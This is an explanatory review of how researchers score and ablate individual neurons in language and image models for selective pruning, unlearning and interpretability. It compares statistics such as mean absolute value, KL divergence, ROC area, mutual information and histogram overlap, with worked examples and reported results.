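Pruning reduced accuracy on code more than on general text, but it damaged both. In OPT-6.7B, the largest OPT model tested, pruning that removed about 80% of the accuracy on code also removed about 20% of the accuracy on general text. When pruning stopped at a 5% loss of accuracy on general text, the loss on code was about 35%. Python was harder to separate from other programming languages than code was from general text.

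The choice of score made a large difference for Galactica's feed-forward neurons but little for OPT's. When Pochinkov and Schoots reversed the task, keeping code and forgetting general text, mean absolute value was no longer the best score for feed-forward neurons, and some of the attention methods did worse than deleting neurons at random. They still judged mean absolute value the most consistent score overall.

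Each of these gaps is the largest over 50 steps, picked after the results were known. Random deletion also produces a gap, which differs in size between the task and its reverse, so a fair comparison would subtract it. Mean absolute value was chosen after the scores had been tested on these same models, so its results may be slightly inflated.

In OPT, attention neurons gave a much smaller gap than feed-forward neurons. Attention may simply be less specialised, but the score could also be missing the right neurons because many aren't centred on zero. A rough comparison between models suggests that off-centre neurons aren't the main explanation. Galactica has no biases, so its attention neurons should be closer to zero on average, and its attention gap is indeed larger than OPT's. But Pythia and RoBERTa have biases, and their attention gaps are about as large as Galactica's or larger.

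Pochinkov and Schoots suggest dropout as the explanation instead. Dropout switches off random neurons at each training step. OPT and Galactica had dropout in their feed-forward layers and Pythia had none, which fits Pythia's smaller feed-forward gap. The three models differ in many other ways, so this is only a hypothesis.

### A sudden collapse in Llama 2

Selective pruning also reduced toxic output. In GPT-2 Large, deleting 6.5% of the attention neurons lowered the share of toxic comments from 3.5% to 0.3%, while perplexity rose from 18.0 to 18.5. In Llama 2 7B, removing 0.5% of the feed-forward neurons and 0.5% of the attention neurons in one step lowered the share from 1.5% to zero. Perplexity barely changed, and accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 33.6% to 33.0%.

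After a second step of the same size, MMLU accuracy was 0% and perplexity was above 100,000. Random guessing would score about 25% on MMLU, so the model had stopped giving usable answers. This didn't happen when Pochinkov and Schoots deleted only attention neurons. They suspect the step removed a few critical feed-forward neurons with very large activations, which affect layer normalisation.

*Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* (Li, Sun and Weng, 2025) independently tested selective pruning on feed-forward neurons in Gemma 2B, Llama 2 7B and two Llama 3 models. Pruning removed mathematical skill and kept coding skill. But when the goal was to remove coding and keep mathematics, the models produced nonsense even with only 0.01% of the neurons deleted, which is about 46 of the 459,000 neurons in Llama 3 8B.

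Li and her coauthors think that coding and mathematics probably share neurons. That may be part of the explanation, but removing a few dozen shared neurons should not turn all output into nonsense unless the model uses them for everything. The neurons behind massive activations are obvious candidates, because many attention heads rely on the extreme values they produce.

The length of the texts could give such a neuron a high score. Suppose its average absolute activation is 0.1 on ordinary tokens and 300 on the first token. If the retain texts have 1,000 tokens each, its mean absolute value on them is 0.4. If the forget texts have only 100 tokens each, the mean is 3.1. The score is then almost 8, even though the neuron responds only to position. Using the root mean square instead would reduce the score to about 3.2, which is still high. Delimiters such as newlines can also trigger massive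 activations, and code has many newlines.

This would explain why the failure depends on which skill one tries to forget, since reversing the task would give the same neuron a very low score. Nobody has shown that this happened in these experiments. One could test it by checking whether the deleted neurons include the massive-activation ones, or by leaving first tokens and delimiters out of the statistics and pruning again.

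### Comparing whole distributions

A score that compares the two distributions directly could detect differences of any shape. Pochinkov and Schoots considered the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D(P\,\Vert\,Q)=\int p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,dx,$$

which is zero only if $P$ and $Q$ are the same. With $P$ for code and $Q$ for general text, it is 0.37 for the two-valued neuron and 2.9 for the neuron centred at 5. For the neuron with rare jumps, a plain histogram gives infinity, because general text never reaches the bin that contains 10.

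They rejected KL divergence mainly because it doesn't distinguish an increase in activity from a decrease. For Gaussian activations, the divergence is 2.9 if a neuron's standard deviation triples on code and 0.65 if it falls to a third. A cutoff of 0.5 would select both neurons, although only the first is more active on code. They also point out that KL divergence takes a lot of computation and is hard to estimate for irregular distributions.

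Histograms take up little memory, so memory use is not a strong reason to avoid them. Estimation is still a problem, but other measures avoid infinite values. One is the area that two histograms share, which *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* uses to find language neurons. The shared area is 60% for the two-valued neuron and 52% for the neuron centred at 5, but 99.9% for the neuron with rare jumps, so this measure would miss that one.

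The missing direction is harder to fix. One could first select neurons whose distributions differ and then keep those with a larger mean absolute value on code. But this rule can't classify the two-valued neuron, which isn't more active on either dataset. That neuron helps the model separate the two kinds of text, and deleting it could harm both.

Li and colleagues avoid deletion with a method called Neuron Adjust. For each feed-forward neuron, they fit one Gaussian to its pre-activations on forget text, with mean $\mu_f$ and standard deviation $\sigma_f$, and another to those on retain text, with $\mu_r$ and $\sigma_r$. They then select the 0.5% to 3% of neurons with the largest $\mu_f-\mu_r$. While the model is running, a pre-activation $v$ that fits the forget distribution better may change to

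$$\mu_r-\sigma_r\,\frac{v-\mu_f}{\sigma_f}.$$

The probability of the change is $p_f/(p_f+p_r)$, where $p_f$ and $p_r$ are the two densities at $v$. Neuron Adjust did better than selective pruning at removing coding skill.

The Gaussian assumption is often reasonable, since many pre-activations are roughly Gaussian, but it fails for a neuron whose pre-activation takes only two values. If those values are +1 and −1, in the proportions given earlier, the fitted Gaussians have means 0.8 and 0 and standard deviations 0.6 and 1. A value of +1 then has a 72% chance of being changed to −0.33, which the neuron never takes on its own. This would also affect about 36% of tokens in general text. The selection rule also excludes neurons whose spread changes while their mean stays the same.

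In the same paper, Li and colleagues also test a method that draws a box around the vectors of feed-forward activations that mathematics questions produce, and blocks the model's answer when a new vector falls inside. The box extends $\alpha$ standard deviations from the mean in every coordinate. In the last layer of Llama 3 8B, which has 14,336 feed-forward neurons, it needed $\alpha=15$ to hold nearly all the mathematics questions. If every neuron were Gaussian, $\alpha=5$ would hold more than 99% of the questions, and if every neuron followed a double exponential distribution, an $\alpha$ of about 10 would. At least some of these neurons must therefore have very long tails.

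### Later scores

Many later methods still use these simple statistics. Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024), in *Modularity in Transformers*, used only the mean absolute value to prune Mistral 7B. They deleted feed-forward neurons until accuracy on one kind of text had fallen by 20%, which took 3.4% of the neurons on average. The side effects were mostly as expected. For example, deleting neurons to reduce accuracy on biomedical papers also reduced accuracy on questions about medicine and anatomy.

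Pruning a model to forget philosophy papers cut its accuracy on European Parliament proceedings to 44% of the original level, a far larger drop than when the proceedings themselves were the target. The proceedings are in many languages, so the method may have deleted neurons for languages that appear in some of the philosophy papers. Neurons selected for different kinds of text also overlapped in similar patterns in trained and randomly initialised models. A high score can therefore reflect differences between the inputs, such as which tokens they contain, rather than a learned skill.

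Liu, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, adapted the scores for models that accept images as well as text. Their method, MANU, repeats the premise that most activations are zero by default and keeps the ratio of forget importance to retain importance. But it redefines the importance functions to compare inputs that include an image with text-only inputs. The mean-absolute term, for example, becomes

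$$\frac{|\bar Z_{\text{multi}}-\bar Z_{\text{text}}|}{\bar Z_{\text{multi}}+\bar Z_{\text{text}}+\epsilon},$$

where $\bar Z_{\text{multi}}$ and $\bar Z_{\text{text}}$ are the mean absolute activations with and without images. MANU adds this to similar terms for frequency and root mean square, and to a term for variance.

If a neuron's activations are ten times as large on the forget data, both with and without images, its mean-absolute and root-mean-square terms don't change. Only the variance term clearly reflects the difference. That term also has no upper limit, while the other three lie between 0 and 1, so it dominates the sum for neurons with large activations and matters little for neurons with small ones.

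MANU still worked moderately well. The researchers trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on profiles of fictitious people, then tried to make it forget a tenth of them. Deleting 2% of the neurons lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions about those people from 49.2% to 38.4%, and accuracy on the other profiles from 46.7% to 44.9%. Deleting 10% lowered the two figures to 34.8% and 34.2%, so the damage was hardly selective. The main comparison was with five methods that don't delete neurons, so it doesn't show whether the new scores are better than the old ones. *PPU-Bench* (2026) uses MANU as a baseline with the same summed score.

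Some newer scores also account for how much a neuron's activation varies. In *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues, 2026), the score is the difference between a neuron's mean absolute activation on the target task and on other tasks, divided by its standard deviation across all prompts. This picks up small but consistent shifts that the ratio understates. If a neuron averages 5.0 on other tasks and 5.3 on the target task, and normally varies by only 0.1, the ratio is just 1.06, but the standardised difference is large. The score still misses the two-valued neuron, because its mean absolute activation is 1 on both sets of tasks.

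Siam and colleagues used the score to keep a skill rather than remove it. Deleting the least task-specific 10% of feed-forward neurons lowered the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model from 94.5% to 92.2%, and selective deletion consistently beat random deletion. When they deleted the most task-specific 10% instead, performance on the task collapsed completely. As the Llama 2 example shows, this collapse may mean that the model lost the skill or that it broke down in general.

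*SEAP* (2025) also combines several statistics: the mean, variance and average norm of each neuron's activations on a task, and the norm of its weights. None of these quantities captures how the neuron's output affects the prediction. In *UnAct*, Muizz, Rafiq and colleagues (2026) found that this effect can matter more than the choice of statistic. They tried to make image classifiers forget one class by weakening the neurons with the highest mean activation on images of that class. This worked in ResNet-18, where the scored units feed directly into the final classifier.

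In a vision transformer with GELU, using the same score left the class to be forgotten almost intact. Most neurons in the late layers had negative mean activations, so the method could select some of them. Weakening these neurons moved their means towards zero, which raised their scores, so the method selected them again in the next round. Counting only positive activations fixed this problem but still left the model 95 points away from one retrained without the class. Muizz and colleagues reduced the gap to 11.5 points by scoring each neuron on its direct contribution to the class's output, using its output weights as well as its activations.

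*SIMU* (2025) measures the effect with gradients. It scales a neuron's activation from zero up to its actual value in small steps and adds up how strongly the model's predictions respond. This uses far more information than a mean absolute value, but the path still starts at zero, so for a neuron that normally stays near 5, most of the path covers values the neuron never takes.

### Whether crude scores are good enough

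There is a good case for the simple scores, which measure how far a deletion moves the residual stream. That measurement doesn't require Gaussian activations, and most neurons peak near zero. The scores also perform respectably against more elaborate methods. When Pochinkov and Schoots made an image classifier forget the class "rocket", accuracy on that class fell from 93.9% to 0%, while accuracy on the other classes fell only from 89.8% to 89.4%. A model retrained from scratch without rockets scored 90.1% on those other classes.

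The shape of individual distributions may also matter less in attention heads than the three made-up neurons suggest. Pochinkov and Schoots used singular value decomposition to change each head's axes. This should change the histograms considerably, but selective pruning worked about as well as before, perhaps slightly worse.

Success on a benchmark is weak evidence that a score ranks neurons correctly, because very different sets of neurons can be removed with little loss. In *Scalpel and Brush* (2026), an AI agent pruned a 1.5-billion-parameter model while trying to preserve its ability to solve differential equations. Two of its attempts removed 12.5% to 15% of the feed-forward neurons, and the pruned models solved 84% to 86% of the problems for one type of equation, down from 88% before pruning. The two sets of removed neurons had only 86 in common, whereas random sets of that size would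 share about 4,700. The ranking still mattered, since the standard methods missed the paper's quality target even when they removed just 5% of the neurons.

The best score can also differ between models. In *Half the Experts, All the Code*, Jha (2026) pruned experts from a Qwen model and a Gemma model. Experts are large groups of feed-forward neurons that a model switches on together. Removing half of them from either model caused no detectable loss on the main coding benchmark, but the best method for choosing which experts to remove from one model was significantly worse on the other. Jha also found that a broken model can have better perplexity than an intact one, which is a reason to test unlearning on real coding problems as well as on next-token prediction.

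*Structurally Different, Functionally Persistent* (2026) uses a stricter test. Removing a selected 0.5% of the parameters reduced three models' scores on a coding benchmark to exactly zero, while removing the same number of other parameters with similar magnitudes did not. None of the models met the paper's criterion for general collapse. The same controls would be useful for testing neuron scores, particularly given what happened to Llama 2.

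A direct comparison would take fairly little compute. One could prune the same number of OPT-1.3B's attention neurons by mean absolute value, by a histogram distance, and at random as a control. If the histogram distance widened the 28.4-point gap substantially, mean absolute value must have missed neurons that matter for code. If the gap stayed the same, unusual activation shapes would be either too rare or too unimportant to affect this kind of pruning.

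## Deciding whether a neuron encodes a task

The importance scores in the previous section compare how active a neuron is on two datasets. Researchers often want to say more, for example that a neuron encodes German or detects code. This can mean that the neuron is more active on the task, that its activation identifies the task, or that the model uses the neuron for the task. Any one of these can be true while the others are false.

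### Activity, identification and use

Suppose a neuron's activations are Gaussian with standard deviation 1, with a mean of 5.3 on code and 5.0 on other text. The neuron is more active on code, but on an equal mix of the two, a guess from one activation about whether a token comes from code will be right only 56% of the time. Conversely, the two-valued neuron from the previous section has the same mean absolute activation on code and general text, yet it allows a correct guess 70% of the time.

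A neuron's activations can also identify a task even when the model doesn't use the neuron for that task, as with most of the German-detecting neurons that Quirke and colleagues ablated. Removing a neuron behind massive activations may ruin the code a model writes, but it ruins the rest of the model's output too. Showing that a model uses a neuron for a particular task therefore requires comparing how much removing it hurts performance on that task and on other inputs.

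Some recent work still relies on activity alone. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, sort the neurons of three Qwen2.5 models into groups that are active on the same texts. They standardise each neuron's activations, take absolute values and average them over the tokens of each text. If a neuron's standardised activation is +1 on half of all tokens and −1 on the rest, this average is 1 for every text, whatever the topic.

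### Measures of identification

The simplest measure is the difference between the neuron's mean on task inputs, $\mu_T$, and its mean on all other inputs, $\mu_O$. It depends on the neuron's scale, so it can't rank neurons fairly unless one divides it by a standard deviation. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, remove the scale in another way:

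$$\text{selectivity}=\frac{\mu_T-\mu_O}{\mu_T+\mu_O}.$$

They worked with image classifiers and took $T$ to be the class with the highest mean activation. For ReLU units, the result lies between 0 (equal means) and 1 (no activity outside the class). It depends only on the ratio of the two means, so it ranks these units in the same order as the forget/retain ratio of mean absolute values.

This index is poorly suited to attention neurons because adding a constant to every activation changes it. With means of 1 and 0.05, selectivity is 0.90. Adding 5 to every activation lowers it to 0.09, although the neuron is just as informative. If the means have opposite signs, the index can exceed 1 or require division by zero.

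The ROC area is the probability that a random task input produces a higher activation than a random non-task input, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for a useless neuron and 1 if every task input ranks above every non-task input. Average precision is the mean precision over all levels of recall as the activation threshold falls. Recall is the share of task inputs above the threshold, and precision is the share of inputs above the threshold that belong to the task. A useless neuron has an average precision of about the task's share of the dataset.

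Mutual information uses the whole distribution. If $y$ says whether an input belongs to the task, then

$$I=\sum_y P(y)\int p(x\mid y)\,\log_2\frac{p(x\mid y)}{p(x)}\,dx.$$

The mutual information between a neuron's activation and the kind of input is zero only if the activations have the same distribution on both kinds, and it can't exceed 1 bit. Histogram estimates of it are too high for small samples. With 200 bins and 1,000 inputs, a neuron that carries no information about the kind of input would still score about 0.14 bits.

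A sparse probe is a classifier, usually linear, that is restricted to a few neurons. A probe on one neuron amounts to a threshold on that neuron's activation. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* uses probes on several neurons to identify tasks that no single neuron identifies well.

When any of these measures is used to pick the best neuron from many, that neuron has to be tested again on a second sample of texts. With 100 task texts and 100 others, the ROC area of a neuron unrelated to the task has a standard error of 0.04. The best of 459,000 such neurons, about as many as Llama 3 8B has in its feed-forward blocks, would score around 0.69 by chance if they were independent.

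### Two hard cases

Two made-up neurons show how far the measures can disagree.

- **Rare firing.** The neuron is silent on 90% of task inputs and has an activation of 10 on the rest. On other inputs it has an activation of 10 in 0.5% of cases and is otherwise silent, for an average of 0.05.
- **Two-sided.** On the task, the activations form two equal Gaussian groups around +2 and −2. On other inputs, they form one group around 0. Each group has a standard deviation of 0.5.

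The table assumes equal numbers of task inputs and other inputs.

| | Rare firing | Two-sided | Useless neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean selectivity | 0.90 | undefined | 0 |
| ROC area | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Average precision | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Mutual information (bits) | 0.04 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Accuracy of the best rule | 55% | 97% | 50% |

The rare-firing neuron looks like an excellent detector when judged by mean selectivity, but it misses nine out of ten task inputs. Its firing is a reliable sign of the task only when the task is common. If one input in 1,000 belongs to the task, only 2% of the inputs that make the neuron fire are task inputs.

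The two means alone don't determine whether a neuron like this is a poor detector. Suppose its activation were exactly 0.05 on all non-task inputs. The means and the selectivity would stay the same, but the activation would identify the task perfectly, because it is never 0.05 on a task input. Yet the ROC area would be 0.1, worse than chance, because most task inputs would produce lower activations than non-task inputs.

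For the two-sided neuron, the rule $|x|>1$ misses 2.3% of task inputs and wrongly flags 4.6% of the others. The difference of means and the ROC area don't detect this separation. Average precision detects half of it, because the group around +2 is at the top of the ranking and the group around −2 is at the bottom. A linear probe on this neuron would be right 73% of the time. But the ratio of mean absolute values is 5, so this neuron would be easy to find with the usual pruning score.

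If both kinds of input are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is half the area that the two histograms share. That area is 91% for the rare-firing neuron and 6% for the two-sided one.

### Object detectors in image networks

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, found real units that resemble the rare-firing case. They recorded over 5,000 units of AlexNet, an early image classifier, on the 721,536 images it classified correctly. In one layer, 1,487 of the 2,239 units they examined had a mean selectivity above 0.9. The most selective unit of all had a selectivity of 0.94, but only 11 of the 100 images that activated it most belonged to its class.

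Mean selectivity also did not single out one class per unit. In the same layer, it averaged 0.85 for units' best classes and 0.83 for their second-best classes. One unit scored 0.81 for both maypoles and chainsaws, but the most common class among its top images was orangutan.

Another unit seemed to detect monarch butterflies. Its selectivity was 0.92, and 59 of its 60 most active images showed monarchs. But those 59 were only about 5% of the 1,241 monarch images in the dataset, and the unit did not activate at all on another 72. When the threshold was set to maximize the gap between the share of monarchs above it and the share of other images above it, about 99% of the images above it were not monarchs.

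That last figure depends heavily on how rare monarchs are. They make up 0.17% of the images, so a unit that fired on just 1% of the others would produce almost six false alarms for every monarch. The gap at the chosen threshold was 0.82, which would give an accuracy of 91% on a balanced sample. The unit is a poor detector on its own, as Gale and her coauthors say, but its activation still carries a lot of information about monarchs, which later layers could combine with information from other units.

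### Judging a neuron by its top examples

Many researchers interpret a neuron by reading the inputs that activate it most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tested this method in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They passed about 625,000 sentences from four datasets through BERT and read the ten sentences with the highest activation for each of 25 neurons (here, coordinates of the final layer's output).

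For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from a set of Wikipedia passages described historical events and began with dates, and those from novels described people taking out documents and other objects. The neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

Two annotators agreed that there was a pattern in 80% of the top-ten lists for neurons, compared with 14% of random lists of sentences. But they also found patterns in 82% of the lists for random directions, so a clear pattern is no evidence that a neuron is special. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, so those at the far end of almost any direction resemble each other. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so the pattern at the far end differs between datasets.

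Ten sentences are 0.006% of the 164,246 from Quora. They don't show how the neuron activates on the rest, so they will miss any second peak at a low or moderate value. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons tied to predicting one particular next token may avoid the illusion, especially when the top examples come from several parts of a varied dataset. It leaves activations below the maximum for future work.

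Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) also point out in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that checking whether the inputs that activate a neuron most contain a concept doesn't show whether other inputs with that concept activate it. For a neuron that responds to all pets and nothing else, the explanation "animal" therefore scores as well as "pet" on this test.

Researchers tested 18 measures of how well a concept fits a neuron. They took a concept that fits a neuron well and corrupted its labels, either by deleting half of them at random or by adding an equal number of false ones. A good measure's score should fall in both tests. Only correlation, cosine similarity, average precision, the F1 score and the overlap between active inputs and labelled inputs passed. The difference of means and the area under the ROC curve failed, mostly when the concept was rare.

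For example, suppose a neuron has an activation of 1 on every picture of a cat and 0 elsewhere, cats appear in 0.1% of pictures, and half of them are black. The label "black cat" then scores almost perfectly on all three measures, with a ROC area of 0.9998, a difference of means of 0.9995 and a mean selectivity of 0.999, but its average precision is 0.5.

Average precision passed when the labels were used to predict whether the neuron was active. Most work on language models instead predicts the label from the activation. That version passed on real neurons but narrowly failed in theory, only because when a concept already covers half of the inputs, adding labels to it results in every input being labeled.

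On neurons whose function is known, such as those in a classifier's output layer, correlation was best at ranking correct explanations above wrong ones, scoring 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.70 for the difference of means. But output neurons are supposed to rise when their class is present, whereas the two-sided neuron's activation has exactly zero correlation with the label. Oikarinen and colleagues describe passing their tests as necessary but not sufficient.

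### Language neurons

Work on multilingual models shows what a change of measure does in practice. Tang, Luo and colleagues, in *Language-Specific Neurons* (2024), record the share of tokens $r_k$ on which a neuron is positive in each language $k$, and compute an entropy:

$$-\sum_k \tilde r_k\ln\tilde r_k,\qquad \tilde r_k=\frac{r_k}{\sum_l r_l}.$$

If a neuron is positive on 30% of Chinese tokens and on 1% of tokens in each of six other languages, its entropy across the seven languages is 0.75, out of a maximum of 1.95. A neuron with low entropy is classed as language-specific. The entropy would be the same if the neuron were positive on only 0.3% of Chinese tokens and 0.01% of tokens in each other language, so the method also requires a minimum share of positive activations.

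Other researchers use average precision to rank neurons by how well their activations identify sentences in the target language. Neurons with unusually low activations on that language rank at the bottom, so these researchers select from both ends of the list. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) instead uses the correlation ratio, which is the share of a neuron's variance explained by the difference between group means. This ratio can detect both unusually high and unusually low activations, but it is still zero for a two-sided neuron, whose group means are equal.

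*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* compares selection by histogram overlap, its own method, with selection by entropy. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two selections share 989 neurons. The table shows the average increase in loss on Wikipedia text after replacing the activations of each language's neurons with their means on the other languages.

| Neurons selected by | Number | Loss on the target language | Loss on other languages |
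|---|---|---|---|
| Both methods | 989 | +0.265 | +0.001 |
| Shared area only | 1,983 | +0.295 | +0.004 |
| Entropy only | 3,598 | +0.103 | +0.021 |

Ablating the neurons that only the entropy method selected did less damage to the target language and more to the others, even though they were the largest group. The difference was greatest for English, where ablating the entropy method's English neurons had no measurable effect, while ablating the shared-area method's raised the loss on English by 1.47. Many of the shared-area method's English neurons have negative activations on English text, so counting positive activations can't find them.

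Entropy also works poorly on the full activations of gated neurons, which are positive about half the time in every language. Selecting neurons by these activations instead of the gate values lowered the ratio of on-target to off-target damage from 23 to 4.5 for entropy and from 274 to 194 for the shared area. The choice of histogram measure mattered little, since three others that ignore scale selected nearly the same neurons.

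Methods that look for neurons specific to one language can miss neurons shared by several. *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?* (2025) therefore also looks for neurons whose activations are often positive in several languages but not all, and weighs each neuron's specificity against how much it participates in solving problems.

### Reading a neuron by ranges

Haider and colleagues argue that one shouldn't assign a whole neuron to one concept. Instead they assign an interval of its activations:

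$$[\mu_c-2.5\,\sigma_c,\ \ \mu_c+2.5\,\sigma_c],$$

where $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$ are the neuron's mean and standard deviation on texts about concept $c$. If these activations are Gaussian, the interval contains about 99% of them.

To test the idea, they tried to make models misclassify one category of text while still classifying the others correctly. They took the neurons with the highest mean absolute activation on the target category and set each to zero, either always or only when its activation fell inside the category's interval. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy Llama-3.2-3B lost with 30% of the neurons selected.

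| Dataset | Target category, either method | Other categories, whole neuron | Other categories, interval only |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 93 | 66 | 48 |
| Emotions | 80 | 70 | 59 |
| Encyclopedia topics | 99 | 91 | 66 |

The interval method's collateral damage was smaller but still severe. The method worked much better in a GPT-2 model that Haider and colleagues had fine-tuned for the task. On the encyclopedia topics, both methods lowered the target category's accuracy by about 80 points, but the other categories lost 15 points with whole neurons and 1.5 with intervals. Zeroing the news neurons entirely raised Llama's perplexity on ordinary text from 7.0 to 12.8, while zeroing them only within intervals raised it to 8.0.

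The interval method also changes fewer activations, which could account for part of its advantage. A fair control would use the same neurons and zero the same number of activations, chosen without regard to the interval.

In Haider and colleagues' results for Llama on the emotions dataset, 42% of the comparisons between two concepts in a neuron had an overlap above 75%, and only 4% had one below 25%, although they describe the overlap between concepts as limited. The intervals are also wide. If another category has the same spread and its centre is one standard deviation away, 93% of its activations fall inside the target's interval. At two standard deviations, 69% do. This probably explains much of the collateral damage.

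An interval built from a mean and a standard deviation also relies on the activations being Gaussian. For the two-sided neuron, the interval runs from −5.2 to 5.2 and includes practically every activation on other inputs. For the rare-firing neuron, it runs from −6.5 to 8.5. Zeroing activations inside this interval would change nothing, because the silent activations are already zero and the informative activations of 10 lie outside it.

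Histograms avoid this problem. One can divide a neuron's activations into bins and compute the share of inputs in each bin that belong to the task. The bins with a high share don't have to be adjacent, so this method works for the two-sided neuron. It needs more labelled data than estimating a mean and a standard deviation, particularly for bins that contain few activations.

### Is the whole a mixture of Gaussian parts?

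If a neuron's activations are Gaussian within each concept, a non-Gaussian overall histogram could be the sum of several bell curves. Haider and colleagues' evidence that activations are Gaussian within concepts includes a test that over 90% of Llama's neurons passed on every dataset. They standardised the activations for each concept and called them practically normal if the cumulative distribution never differed from a Gaussian's by more than 0.1.

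That limit is very generous. The largest difference is 0.062 for a double exponential. For two equal Gaussian groups, it is 0.059 if their centres are three standard deviations apart and 0.099 if they are four apart. All three would pass, although the last has two clear peaks. The test might therefore miss two islands of activation of equal size, although Haider and colleagues argue that separate islands would have shown up.

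The low average kurtosis that they report is better evidence against very long tails, but two-peaked neurons could offset long-tailed ones in the average.

Their setup also favours a Gaussian result. They use "neuron" to mean a coordinate of the residual stream in the second-to-last layer, and each coordinate sums contributions from many earlier blocks. For Llama and GPT-2, they recorded it once per text, when the model was about to name the category, which removes most of the variation between kinds of token. For Llama, they also kept only the texts that the model had classified correctly. Attention and feed-forward neurons, recorded across all the tokens of a text, could easily behave differently.

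A mixture of enough Gaussians can approximate any distribution, so a good fit is weak evidence for the claim if we can choose the parts freely. The claim becomes testable if labels such as topic or language define the parts in advance. Each part must then be Gaussian, with its own mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and the parts together determine the overall distribution.

For example, if a share $\pi_c$ of inputs belongs to concept $c$ and $\delta_c$ is the distance of $\mu_c$ from the overall mean, the kurtosis of the whole must be

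$$\frac{\sum_c \pi_c\,(3\sigma_c^4+6\sigma_c^2\delta_c^2+\delta_c^4)}{\left[\sum_c \pi_c\,(\sigma_c^2+\delta_c^2)\right]^2}.$$

Running totals are enough to compare this prediction with the measured kurtosis. If the measured value is clearly higher, at least some of the parts have longer tails than a Gaussian. A match wouldn't prove the claim, because the effects of long-tailed and short-tailed parts can cancel out.

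Differences in mean between topics rarely produce long tails on their own. If four equally common topics have centres one standard deviation apart, their combined activations have a kurtosis of 2.6, below the Gaussian's 3. A neuron reaches the double exponential's kurtosis of 6 only if it responds to a rare concept with a distant mean or to concepts with very different spreads.

Several other findings would count against the claim. The far tails of a finite mixture of Gaussians curve downward like a parabola on a logarithmic plot, so tails that stay straight within each concept would contradict it. A spike of exact zeros, which occurs in any ReLU neuron that is sometimes off, would also contradict it. A SiLU gate value has a minimum, so it can't be exactly Gaussian on any language.

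Separate peaks may also not correspond to any labels. For example, if they arise because an attention head divides its attention between two tokens, splitting the data by topic would leave two peaks in every topic. If finer and finer labels don't make the activations within each group more Gaussian, the labels probably don't explain the distribution's shape.

### Testing whether the model uses the neuron

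Morcos and colleagues tested whether selective units matter by setting single units to zero and measuring how much the loss increased. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and this increase was only 0.095. In a network for the ten-class CIFAR-10 images, it was −0.43, mostly because of the early layers. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, selective units were no more important than others. Mutual information, a better measure of how well a unit identifies a class, predicted the increase in loss just as poorly.

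These experiments measured the loss over all classes. In a network with 1,000 classes, removing a unit could completely destroy recognition of one class yet lower overall accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. Gale and colleagues cite a later study in which removing the most selective units tended to hurt the corresponding classes more than the others. This comparison between classes is the relevant one for deciding whether the network uses a unit for its class.

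Redundancy also limits what single ablations can show, because if ten units carry the same information, removing any one may do nothing. Removing many units at once avoids this problem. Even so, *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that removing the most selective units from a trained ResNet-50 did less harm than removing random ones. Leavitt and Morcos, in *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), instead penalised selectivity during training. As *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) summarises the results, networks don't need class selectivity, and it sometimes makes them worse.

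Neurons that identify a language seem to matter more, at least when researchers remove them together and test the model in that language. In Llama-3.1-8B, replacing the neurons selected by the shared-area method lowered reading comprehension scores in the target language by an average of 4.9 points and left scores in other languages essentially unchanged. The unmodified model scored 47% on this test, where guessing gives 25%. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* reports that the entropy method lowered scores by 2.8 points, though it changed about 50% more neurons.

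Researchers can also switch neurons on instead of removing them. *Finding Experts in Transformer Models* (2020) ranked the units of GPT-2 Large by average precision for a concept such as football. When the top 50 of 414,720 units were held at fixed values, the model wrote about football. *Self-conditioning pre-trained language models* (2021) describes a later version of the method, which sets each selected unit to its average value on texts that contain the concept. The football result shows that later layers respond to these units, but the model may not depend on them when it writes about football without this intervention, because other units may normally produce the same effect.

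*CRANE* selects language neurons by their relevance to the model's output rather than by their activations. It finds that neurons that contribute disproportionately to one language also take part in processing others. Finding language neurons does not guarantee that they will be useful. In *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) tried to use them to improve performance on languages with little training data, without success.

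Even if ablating neurons selectively affects one language, that doesn't show what the neurons respond to. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) argues that models represent the writing system more strongly than the structure of the language. A "Japanese" neuron could therefore respond to Japanese characters rather than to the language itself. Repeating the ablation on Japanese text written in Latin letters would help distinguish these possibilities.

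## Choosing the value that replaces a removed neuron

The result of ablating a neuron depends partly on the replacement value, because a poorly chosen value can itself cause damage. The table lists five options.

| Ablation | What replaces the activation |
|---|---|
| Zero | 0 |
| Mean | The neuron's average over a dataset |
| Peak | The midpoint of the fullest bin in the neuron's histogram |
| Resampling | The neuron's activation on another, randomly chosen input |
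| Optimal | The constant that gives the lowest loss, which researchers find by training |

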